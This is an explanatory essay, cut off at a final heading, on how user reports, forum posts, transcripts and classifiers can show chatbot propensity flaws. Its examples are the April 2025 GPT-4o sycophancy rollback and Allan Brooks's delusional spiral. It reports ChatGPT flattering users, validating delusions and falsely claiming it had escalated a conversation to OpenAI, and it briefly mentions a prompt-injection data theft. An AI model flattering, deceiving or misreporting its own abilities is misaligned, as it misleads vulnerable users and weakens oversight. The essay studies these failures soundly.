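# How scattered user anecdotes become evidence of a flaw in an AI model's behavior

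## What a propensity flaw is and why one conversation cannot prove it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what a user writes. Some people talk to these chatbots for months. Particularly since 2025, users and their relatives have shared long chat histories in which a chatbot flattered the user, claimed to be conscious, or agreed that the user had made a world-changing discovery, while the user's work and relationships fell apart.

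Suppose a woman finds the full record of her brother's last three months of chatbot messages on his laptop. She can see an idle question about physics turn into a theory of everything, and the chatbot's replies grow warmer as the theory grows wilder. She finds this disturbing and wants to tell someone. But the record covers only one man's exchanges with one chatbot, and it is not obvious what anyone can conclude from it about the model, or even about what happened to her brother.

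Here, a report is one person's account of a bad experience with a chatbot, with or without the messages attached. A transcript is the recorded messages of one conversation, and a person's chat history is all of their transcripts.

### Tendencies and single failures

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A propensity flaw is therefore an undesirable tendency of a model. The evidence for it is how often the model behaves a certain way across conversations, which a single output cannot show.

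A single prompt can demonstrate some other kinds of flaw. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an AI agent reads the page, and the agent sends the user's private data to the attacker. Anyone who repeats the steps can watch it happen. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays outsiders for reports of such problems, and for this kind of attack it requires that the behavior recur in at least 50% of attempts. A tendency that surfaces in one long conversation out of 2,000 occurs at a thousandth of that rate. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws case by case, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which reports of a tendency to flatter people seldom do.

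A tendency can still be a real flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of some explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Excessive flattery easily fits this definition, but it is hard to demonstrate.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The judges most often rejected a report because it showed a known kind of failure once, with no sign that the failure was systematic. They eventually settled on paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstrated pattern, because an individual failure may point to a systematic problem or may merely reflect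 which prompts somebody happened to try. The contest software also logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't submit the failures and leave out the successes, as someone posting a screenshot on social media can.

More of a good propensity is not always better. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the chance of success on a task as rising when a propensity passes a lower limit and falling again when it passes an upper one. Agreement with the user plausibly works like this. A chatbot that contested every remark would be useless, so the flaw lies in agreeing too much, in situations where agreement does damage. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also point out that evaluators usually reduce a propensity to a single rate over a collection of prompts, and that this rate depends on which situations the collection contains.

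### Sycophancy, delusional spirals and memory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 donated chat histories, lists several forms, including attributing historic or cosmic significance to the user's ideas, explaining away counterevidence, and claiming to understand the user as nobody else does.

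A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes it as starting when a user offers an unusual, grandiose or paranoid idea. The model responds with encouragement and sometimes helps build the imaginary world. The user comes back with more, and the model keeps giving attention and reassurance without the pushback that a friend or therapist would normally give. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one, so once a spiral has begun, the later replies partly follow from the earlier ones. Hundreds of messages in one spiral therefore can't be counted as hundreds of separate demonstrations of the flaw.

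Earlier conversations can also affect a chatbot's answers. Some chatbots save notes about a user, or retrieve passages from old conversations, and feed them into new ones. Some users do this by hand. Moore and colleagues found people who devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, including one who pasted the same text into conversation after conversation to restore a personality. So if the sister types her brother's last question into a fresh account, she may get a sensible answer even if he reported his own conversation accurately.

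### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press calls the resulting crises "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Ashleigh Golden, who teaches psychiatry at Stanford, said in a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that no clinical manual contains the term, but she thought it described a real and concerning pattern of chatbots reinforcing delusions.

One complaint about the term "AI psychosis" is that it is inaccurate. Psychosis is a broad syndrome that can include hallucinations and disorganized thought, while the publicized cases mostly involve delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, called the term a misnomer in a WIRED article that O'Toole (2025) shared on a mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. He preferred "AI delusional disorder".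 Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

The other complaint, which matters more for counting cases, is that the label lumps different kinds of people together. Jeff Clark, a psychiatrist quoted in TechRadar's *‘They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care’*, sees it applied to software developers who lose sleep over their AI tools, people who believe a chatbot is a person, and patients with an existing psychotic disorder whose new delusions involve a chatbot. John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, makes a similar point in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). He says any case involving AI gets the label, which makes it harder to identify the people a chatbot may really have made ill. After reading the news, he expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. He would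 rather ask whether the chatbot was the catalyst of a first illness, an amplifier of an existing one, a co-author of risky plans, or simply the object of the delusion.

Some clinicians keep the term anyway. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses it only as a description, without claiming a new syndrome or causation. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that patients have always worked the technology of their day into their delusions, but grants that books and films did not respond to them. The research on this is thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on written vignettes.

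### Four claims that need different evidence

People who publish a disturbing chat history usually want to say several things at once. It pays to pull them apart:

- The exchange took place: the chatbot really produced these messages.
- The model does this repeatedly, with other people too.
- The model does it more than another model does, or more than its own earlier version did.
- The behavior contributed to the harm.

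The sister needs an authentic and preferably complete transcript to show that the exchange took place. A dated export from the account is better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone could crop. She also needs to know what her brother was talking to. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location to fix a problem, yet most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

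Repetition is a claim about a rate, so it takes many conversations and a known total. The comparison between models takes two rates, from users who resemble each other and talk about similar things; otherwise a model may look worse only because more lonely people use it late at night. (Timing sometimes helps, as when complaints followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and OpenAI rolled it back.)

Whether a chatbot contributed to harm depends largely on facts outside the transcript. Torous warns that press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia, or weeks of lost sleep and isolation. He imagines a person in the early stages of schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. This person's illness would probably develop even without the chatbot. He then imagines a patient who has managed a known illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot makes it worse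 by keeping them up all night. The messages might look much alike in both cases.

Even a strong pattern in the messages doesn't establish which way the causation runs. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbot claims of sentience occur much more often in longer conversations, but they say only that these topics could "promote or result from" over-engagement. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a model's sycophancy and false outputs. This seems plausible, though they call the mechanism provisional. If they are right, the chatbot is one of several contributors.

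Some of the four claims can be true when others are false. A transcript may be genuine and the harm severe even though the model hardly ever behaves that way. Or the model may flatter everyone constantly, with little effect on most people. The sister's file can establish that the exchange took place and, together with medical records, may provide some evidence of harm. It is a reason to investigate whether the behavior is repeated, but it is almost no evidence of how the model compares with others.

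### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a behavior occurs in 1 of 2,000 long conversations, independently each time. A user who has 20 such conversations has about a 1% chance of encountering it at least once, since 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.01. A service with 10 million long conversations a week produces about 5,000 cases in that week.

Users who report the flaw and users who say they have never seen it are then both telling the truth. If 500,000 people have 20 long conversations each, about 5,000 will see it happen and roughly 495,000 will not. Of those 5,000, about two dozen will see it at least twice by chance.

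The developer's own tests may also miss a flaw that appears in one of every 2,000 conversations. A thousand test conversations would turn up no cases about 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching at least one would take about 6,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about single queries. Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The paper's general formula for the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces one.

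The subscript matters because the chance differs from query to query. An average of 1 in 2,000 might mean that every conversation carries the same risk, or that one conversation in a thousand carries a risk of one half and the rest carry none. In the second case, replaying the brother's conversation would reproduce the behavior about half the time, even though the behavior is rare across the service. A behavior can therefore be both rare and easy to reproduce, and showing that it is one does not show whether it is the other. Memory also breaks the assumption of independence, since a user who has seen the behavior once may be much more likely to see it again.

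### Who reports, and out of how many

The 10 million conversations in the example are a denominator, the number of users or conversations among which the reported cases arose. Outsiders rarely know this number, and the rate also depends on which denominator is used. Those 5,000 cases are 0.05% of long conversations, but if the service also handles a billion short ones, they are about 0.0005% of all conversations, and a company could truthfully publish either figure.

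Outsiders also don't know the reporting rate, which is the share of people with the bad experience who report it. Fifty reports a week could come from 5,000 cases if 1% are reported, or from 100 cases if half are, a fiftyfold difference in the number of cases.

The people who report are also not a fair sample of those affected. Someone deep in a delusional spiral believes the chatbot and sees nothing to complain about, so a report tends to come later, after recovery, or from a relative. Many people never find the right channel. Longpre and colleagues met AI researchers who did not know about existing ones. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed let the reporter stay anonymous, so people with embarrassing stories may not report them.

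Social media then filters the reports again by favoring problems that make a good post, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Sycophancy in GPT-4o affected nearly everyone and was easy to joke about, whereas an undramatic failure that affects a small group may never spread. The cases that outsiders see can therefore be more lurid than the typical case and far fewer than the true total. Dai and colleagues conclude that one bad experience need not imply a problem with the system, that an accumulation of similar ones might, and that posts cannot establish prevalence or cause without usage data.

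That makes each full transcript valuable. It can show who first brought up the false belief, whether the chatbot ever pushed back, and what had changed by the nine-hundredth message. A summary or a screenshot loses these details. But the transcript may also contain the brother's diagnosis, his sexual fantasies, his thoughts of suicide and his opinion of his employer, and much about relatives who never used the chatbot. Deleting the names does little to protect anyone's privacy if the story is recognizable, and the person whose permission matters most may still believe that the chatbot was right.

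## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: public complaints that led to a rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because users complained that it flattered them. Anyone could check these complaints in a few minutes, which is unusual for a propensity flaw. OpenAI later explained what its own tests had shown.

### From release to rollback

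OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the new version had better "intelligence and personality", according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. Replying that Friday to a user who found the model "very yes-man like lately", he agreed and promised a fix, The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports.

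Over the weekend people posted examples on X and Reddit. Many were silly, with users typing deliberately stupid prompts and getting heaps of praise. According to Fortune, the blogger Tim Urban gave the model some chapters of his manuscript and wrote that he now felt "like Mark Twain". Others were alarming. Babel reported that ChatGPT validated flat-earth beliefs and conspiracy theories, and warmly affirmed a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. According to Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a Reddit user described telling the chatbot about a decision to stop taking medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case, and the quoted reply doesn't show whether the user had really stopped.

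On Sunday Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI's own tests had shown

OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. In it, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The software developer Simon Willison criticized this post as relatively thin. He was much happier with the longer account that followed on May 2, which he wrote on his blog reminded him of a good postmortem on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

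The longer account describes how user ratings got into the training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

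For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Someone told that his business plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up before he finds out whether the plan works. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

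Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behavior:

- Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. They seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy.

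OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and also covered some high-stakes topics such as suicide. So the company had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions, and it later said it had been wrong to go with the test results.

The flattery was common, unlike flaws that developers miss because they occur in only one of several thousand conversations. A larger test of the same kind would still have missed it, because nobody was scoring the answers for flattery. The flattery may even have improved the update's results in the A/B test. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote at the time that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate them once they are everywhere. OpenAI's account fits her guess, but it includes no figures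 from the A/B test that would confirm or refute it.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and false statements as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. It had told users little about the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first statement, it had also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality.

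Most of these promises are about catching problems before release. The company thanked the people who had spoken up and said it was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback", but neither statement included a way to report a conversation that had gone wrong.

### Why these anecdotes were good evidence

The number of posts proved little, because even a very rare fault could have produced that many. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in a million had received an absurd reply and posted it, there would have been 500 posts, and The Star mentions only dozens on the ChatGPT forum.

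Reproducing the behavior provided much stronger evidence than screenshots. A skeptical reader could type a terrible idea into ChatGPT and read the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the updated model flattered the user in half of all conversations. A reader who tried it five times would have a 97% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the behavior occurred in only one conversation out of 2,000, that chance would be about 0.25%. A behavior that most people can reproduce when they try must therefore be common, and outsiders can infer this without OpenAI's usage figures. It also matters less whether someone cropped or faked a particular screenshot.

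Many users experimented with the model. Dai and colleagues found posts that reported problems in real use, such as worse performance on quantitative tasks, alongside posts about informal attempts to break the model, such as trying it on monologues by unsavory fictional characters. The second kind needs more careful reading. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. This is a serious failure, but the user all but dictated the answer, so the example is weak evidence of what ChatGPT would say to someone with an eating disorder who asked for advice.

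Similar complaints also came in a sudden wave, which suggested that the software was the cause. A new model version reaches everyone within a day or two, while the number of lonely or ill users hardly changes over a weekend.

The dates of the complaints and the update don't match exactly, however. Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* describes weeks of complaints before Altman's Sunday post. The user he answered on Friday had written "lately", and Altman blamed more than one update. The April release most likely made an existing tendency much worse, in which case the rollback removed only the increase. An outsider could not have distinguished the increase from the existing tendency using the posts alone. OpenAI could compare the versions directly, and it confirmed that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

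None of the posts proved that the update had injured anyone, and OpenAI rolled it back without such proof. It had an earlier version ready to restore, so it would have lost little if it had been wrong about the danger.

### Likes and reposts as a way of pooling

A company can ignore one complaint about an annoying chatbot, and its staff may never see thousands of separate complaints together. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the social network X solved this problem by accident, because its likes, reposts and feed-ranking algorithm worked as a "quasi-aggregation scheme". Posts about sycophancy dominated the feed for a few days, which showed that many users had experienced the behavior and considered it a problem.

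The posts also moved between platforms. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduces an April 27 post on X in which someone shared an image, credited it to a Reddit user, and asked when OpenAI would pull the model. Reposting like this could bring one conversation to many people who never read the ChatGPT forum.

Likes and reposts are a crude way to count how many users saw a flaw. A thousand reposts of one screenshot still represent one conversation. People can like a post because it's funny, without having seen the behavior themselves, and those who tried the model and noticed nothing odd have little reason to say so. Likes and reposts measure attention, which in this case happened to track a real and widespread fault.

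Dai and colleagues describe this as luck, because social media strongly favors problems that make a good post. A fault that takes 40 messages to develop does not fit into one screenshot, and even a popular post may never reach or convince anyone who controls the model. They propose aggregated individual reporting, a standing system that collects reports about one AI system, pools them over time and ties the result to action.

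### The "spiritual delusions" accounts

In the same weeks, Reddit users made a different kind of complaint in a thread titled "Chatgpt-induced psychosis". They described partners and relatives who had come to believe that a chatbot was revealing cosmic truths to them. According to NDTV's *Experts Alarmed After Some ChatGPT Users Experience Bizarre Delusions*, one man was convinced that ChatGPT treated him as a messiah. Miles Klee drew on such accounts for a Rolling Stone article in May 2025.

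Klee retold one case in an interview for KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. A woman he calls Kat said her husband started using a chatbot around 2023, at first to compose messages to her. He moved on to philosophical questions and was soon always on his phone. Within weeks, Klee says, her husband had become someone she hardly recognized. He told her he could save the universe. At their last meeting, after they had separated, he made her switch off her phone because he feared spies, and said he knew secrets too astonishing for her to believe.

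The April update can't explain a case that began about two years before it. Dai and colleagues make the same point about the Reddit accounts, many of which described episodes that had already lasted for weeks, and attribute these episodes to longer patterns of interaction. Klee likewise says his cases all involve many hours spent with a chatbot.

Long use also makes these accounts much harder to check. A reader can't reproduce what happened to Kat's marriage by typing a few sentences into ChatGPT. The story comes from Kat, who saw her husband change but knew his conversations mostly through him. Klee stresses that such delusions have also affected people with no diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related illness, but someone without a diagnosis may still have been falling ill before the first message.

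OpenAI did not withdraw a model over these accounts or publish a comparable postmortem in the weeks that followed. Klee found that AI companies said vaguely that they were aware of some risks, but did not address how many people were affected. He noticed a more specific admission only after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade over long interactions.

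Dai and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The obvious one is that a rollback could fix the sudden jump in flattery, while delusions that build over months are a more complicated problem. They also speculate that Reddit threads and magazine features pool complaints less effectively than X does, because both emphasize individual stories, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions.

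The first explanation probably matters more. OpenAI had no earlier version known to be free of the problem. The platform alone can't account for the difference, because Reddit also had many posts about flattery, and at least one screenshot from there spread on X within days. Kat's complaint, unlike the one about flattery, couldn't be shown in full in a single image.

### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

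Complaints that never go viral may still be detectable if someone counts them. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The posts came from 89,346 users, most of whom posted only once, so a few enthusiasts could not have produced the trends.

Without deciding in advance what to look for, the researchers converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring patterns in such lists, to describe the posts with 128 features. A language model gave each feature a plain name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers dropped 42 features that were too generic, too rare or off the subject. They had a language model label every post with whichever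 of the remaining 86 applied, then calculated the share of each day's posts that had each feature.

They then asked whether these shares changed direction when OpenAI released something. For each feature they fitted the line

λ(t) = β₀ + Σⱼ γⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ)

where λ(t) is the share of posts on day t, β₀ is the starting level, and τⱼ is the date of one of twelve major releases. Before a release its term equals zero. Afterwards the term adds γⱼ to the slope, so the line can bend only on release dates. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend if it appeared in at least half of them.

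| Subject of the post | Share in January 2023 | Later share | Release at which the line bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (peak, April 2025) | GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 |
| AI consciousness or sentience | 1.5% | 2.8% (peak, April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 30, 2024 |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | None |

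Posts about therapy and posts about companionship both began to increase when GPT-4o came out, almost a year before the rollback. The two kinds of posts came largely from different people. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 carried both labels.

To find out whether anyone could have noticed the problem at the time, Dai, Garcia and colleagues replayed the posts in order through a monitoring method they call PuLSE. It learned its first set of features from the forum's early months and learned a new set whenever the old one no longer described incoming posts well. For each monitored feature, it tested whether the share of new posts showing any trace of that feature had risen more than 5% above its past level. The researchers set the test so that the chance of a false alarm about any of the monitored features was at most 10%, however long it ran.

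The earliest warning about therapy came on October 29, 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o and six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

The result depends on choices made with hindsight. The researchers picked the therapy features by hand, already knowing that therapy would matter. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time, but they concede that it might not have seemed important to anyone. The therapy feature learned in March 2023 never triggered an alarm because it described later posts too poorly. The replay is good evidence that someone who had chosen to watch for the rise could have detected it in 2024, but it does not show that the method would have found an unknown problem unaided.

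OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance as a concern in the safety document it published for GPT-4o in August 2024, so it might have learned little from an alarm in October. Outsiders would have learned more, because press coverage of chatbot therapy then consisted mostly of personal stories.

The study can't establish that GPT-4o caused the rise. Because the fitted lines can change slope only on release dates, the method attributes any change in the spring of 2024 to a nearby release, whatever caused it. OpenAI had also rolled out ChatGPT's memory that April. The researchers say they make no causal claim in the formal sense, though they find it striking that so many emotional subjects turn upwards in the same period.

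The shares of posts are also a very poor estimate of how common this use of ChatGPT is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and they post what they think is worth posting. They write less about a subject as it becomes routine. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the total, which hardly means that programmers gave up on ChatGPT. The gap between posts and use was extreme in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. At least 30.5% of the complaints about the change involved emotional engagement, whereas OpenAI's researchers classified only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social-emotional. Dai, Garcia and colleagues take the difference as some evidence of how much this use matters to people.

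Finally, a propensity flaw concerns how the model responds, but the rising line tracks how people used ChatGPT. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship were also personal stories of a positive effect, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Some of these users may have had excellent help, but others may have been praising a chatbot for agreeing with everything they said, and their posts would look much the same.

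## Single transcripts checked by reporters and courts

A reader can judge from a transcript, but not from a forum post, whether the chatbot was helping someone or merely agreeing with him. In 2025, reporters and lawyers began to publish extracts from very long transcripts. They closely examined one belonging to Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business and lives in Ontario, Canada.

### Allan Brooks's 21 days

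Brooks started using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails, recipes and occasionally complaining about life. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms, then began sharing his own ideas about numbers. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of his lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes many of the messages that followed. The quotations come from his chats, but his lawyers' account of why ChatGPT wrote these messages and how they affected him remains an allegation.

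When Brooks said that existing mathematics looked like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Over the following days he developed a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". It reported successful simulations, then told him that the theory could crack the encryption protecting global payments. Brooks emailed warnings to the U.S. National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies with ChatGPT's help. When nobody answered, ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

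Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of this was real. His lawyers count more than 50 such requests and allege that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Early on May 13 he asked whether it was stuck in "some role playing loop". It replied that it wasn't, and that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys". Six days later he mentioned that his brother suspected mania. ChatGPT replied that things did look wild from the outside, but that he was neither manic nor delusional.

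He finally described the discoveries to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". By then he had spent about 300 hours on a conversation of more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

All fifty requests got reassurance, but they belong to a single spiral, so they show how persistent the behavior was there and can't be used to estimate its rate among other users. If the requests had been independent trials, the result would put the chance of an honest answer below about 6%, with 95% confidence, since 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045.

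### How the New York Times checked the transcript

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told Brooks's story in The New York Times in August 2025. They asked him for his entire ChatGPT history instead of the passages he found most damning. The export covered his ordinary use since 2023 as well as more than 3,000 pages from the spiral. With his permission, they sent parts of it to outside experts and to OpenAI.

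One of the experts, the mathematician Terence Tao, checked the mathematics and found it nonsensical, according to StationLM's *Galaxy Brain*, a summary of a podcast interview with Hill. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw a model agreeing excessively with its user, as Nolan recounts. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, saw signs of a manic episode, though she was reading messages and had not examined Brooks. The fourth expert, Jared Moore, later led the Stanford study of 19 donated chat histories.

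The case depends on Tao's check, because extravagant praise is sycophancy only if the work doesn't deserve it. Brooks and most readers of the transcript couldn't tell whether chronoarithmics was any good.

Hill and Freedman also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continue the conversation from various points. Both went along with the discovery much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had dismissed it when Brooks described it in a new conversation. The most likely explanation is that hundreds of pages of enthusiasm lead a model to respond with more enthusiasm, whichever company built it.

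This makes it harder to blame ChatGPT alone, but it doesn't show that the other models would have led Brooks to the same beliefs. Claude and Gemini started from a text that ChatGPT had already filled with praise. If either had been answering from the first question about pi, it might have objected early, and the later pages would not have been written. Testing that would require whole conversations with each model from the beginning.

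### What Steven Adler measured

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, studied the same chats in full and published his analysis in October 2025. He used classifiers from OpenAI, which are automated tests that check each message for a particular trait. Brooks's lawyers reproduce his results for one conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", in which ChatGPT wrote more than 200 messages:

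| Trait | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirms the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler added that the rates varied between conversations, so these figures don't describe the whole three weeks. It's also hard to know how unusual they are, because the lawyers give no percentages for ordinary users, and a cheerful tutor who praises every question might set off some of the same classifiers. Running the classifiers on a random sample of long conversations would provide a comparison.

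The results show that software could pick out the behavior without anyone reading the transcript. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the classifiers but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks's lawyers allege either that the company's safeguards failed or that it chose not to use them on such conversations. Adler's analysis can't show which happened, because he ran the classifiers himself, months later. Only OpenAI's records could show what it was running in May.

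Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely claimed it could report the conversation to OpenAI. Once Brooks had stopped believing in the theory, he asked ChatGPT to alert the company. It said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it said that the conversation was in line for human review as a "high-severity incident". Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such ability, but the messages were so insistent that he began to doubt himself. He asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT couldn't do this. In his post, which Futurism quotes, he called the exchange "one of the most painful parts for me to read".

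Other users may have had the same experience. Anyone who believes such a promise has no reason to complain elsewhere, so a false promise of this kind lowers the reporting rate among people who tried to report.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. Adler describes most of the replies as generic or misdirected, including advice on personalization settings. After several emails, a support agent wrote that the experience pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards", and Brooks's lawyers treat this as an admission. The statement did come from OpenAI's staff, but a support agent may know little about how the model works.

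They make similar use of ChatGPT's confession. When Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT first defended the theory, then conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". The complaint presents this under a heading that describes both ChatGPT and OpenAI as acknowledging manipulation. Although a transcript is excellent evidence of what a model wrote, it is poor evidence that the model's statements about itself are true. Brooks was angry by then and wanted an apology, so ChatGPT may have again been agreeing with its user.

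### Checks that make a transcript credible

Brooks's case suggests a set of checks, each of which rules out an innocent explanation for a shocking passage.

The first worry is that someone faked or trimmed the text. A screenshot can also mislead by showing a reply that took many attempts to get, since ChatGPT lets people edit an earlier message and generate a new reply. Even a full export could be altered by its owner, so the company's response is useful. When Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied that "these interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT" and apparently did not dispute that they had taken place.

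The message denying role-play is timestamped 2:56 a.m. on May 13, 2025, two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April update. Brooks was therefore talking to a version that OpenAI had restored because it was supposed to be less flattering. His lawyers also make this point, which supports the view that the rollback removed only part of the problem.

Timestamps are less reliable for measuring how long someone spent chatting. Three hundred hours over 21 days is more than 14 hours a day, while the figure in the complaint is "over ten hours per day". Both could be roughly right. A timestamp shows when someone sent a message but not how long they spent reading, so any total depends on how one counts the gaps between messages.

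Brooks's lawyers name GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated that model several times without renaming it. To identify the version, an investigator also needs the date and, preferably, the company's record of which version answered each message.

Custom instructions and memory can change a chatbot's behavior without appearing in the conversation. A user writes custom instructions once, and they apply to every chat. Someone who had told ChatGPT to be a devoted admirer could then produce alarming screenshots. Memory can have a similar effect without the user intending it. Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT used stored details about him to keep him engaged. Checking this would require the saved memories as they stood in May, since later conversations may have changed them.

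Role-play is harder to rule out because a novelist and a man with delusions might type the same words. On May 13, Brooks asked ChatGPT outright whether this was a game, and it answered that it was not. That exchange makes it difficult to argue that the conversation was deliberate role-play.

Other people and records can confirm events outside the chat. Brooks says in the transcript that he had contacted security agencies, and his sent emails would confirm it. His brother and friends could describe how he behaved, and OpenAI has its own copy of his correspondence with support. This evidence can establish that he acted on the belief, but not that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. The claim that he had no earlier mental illness comes from him and his lawyers, and testing it would take medical records.

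### The Wall Street Journal's search of shared chats

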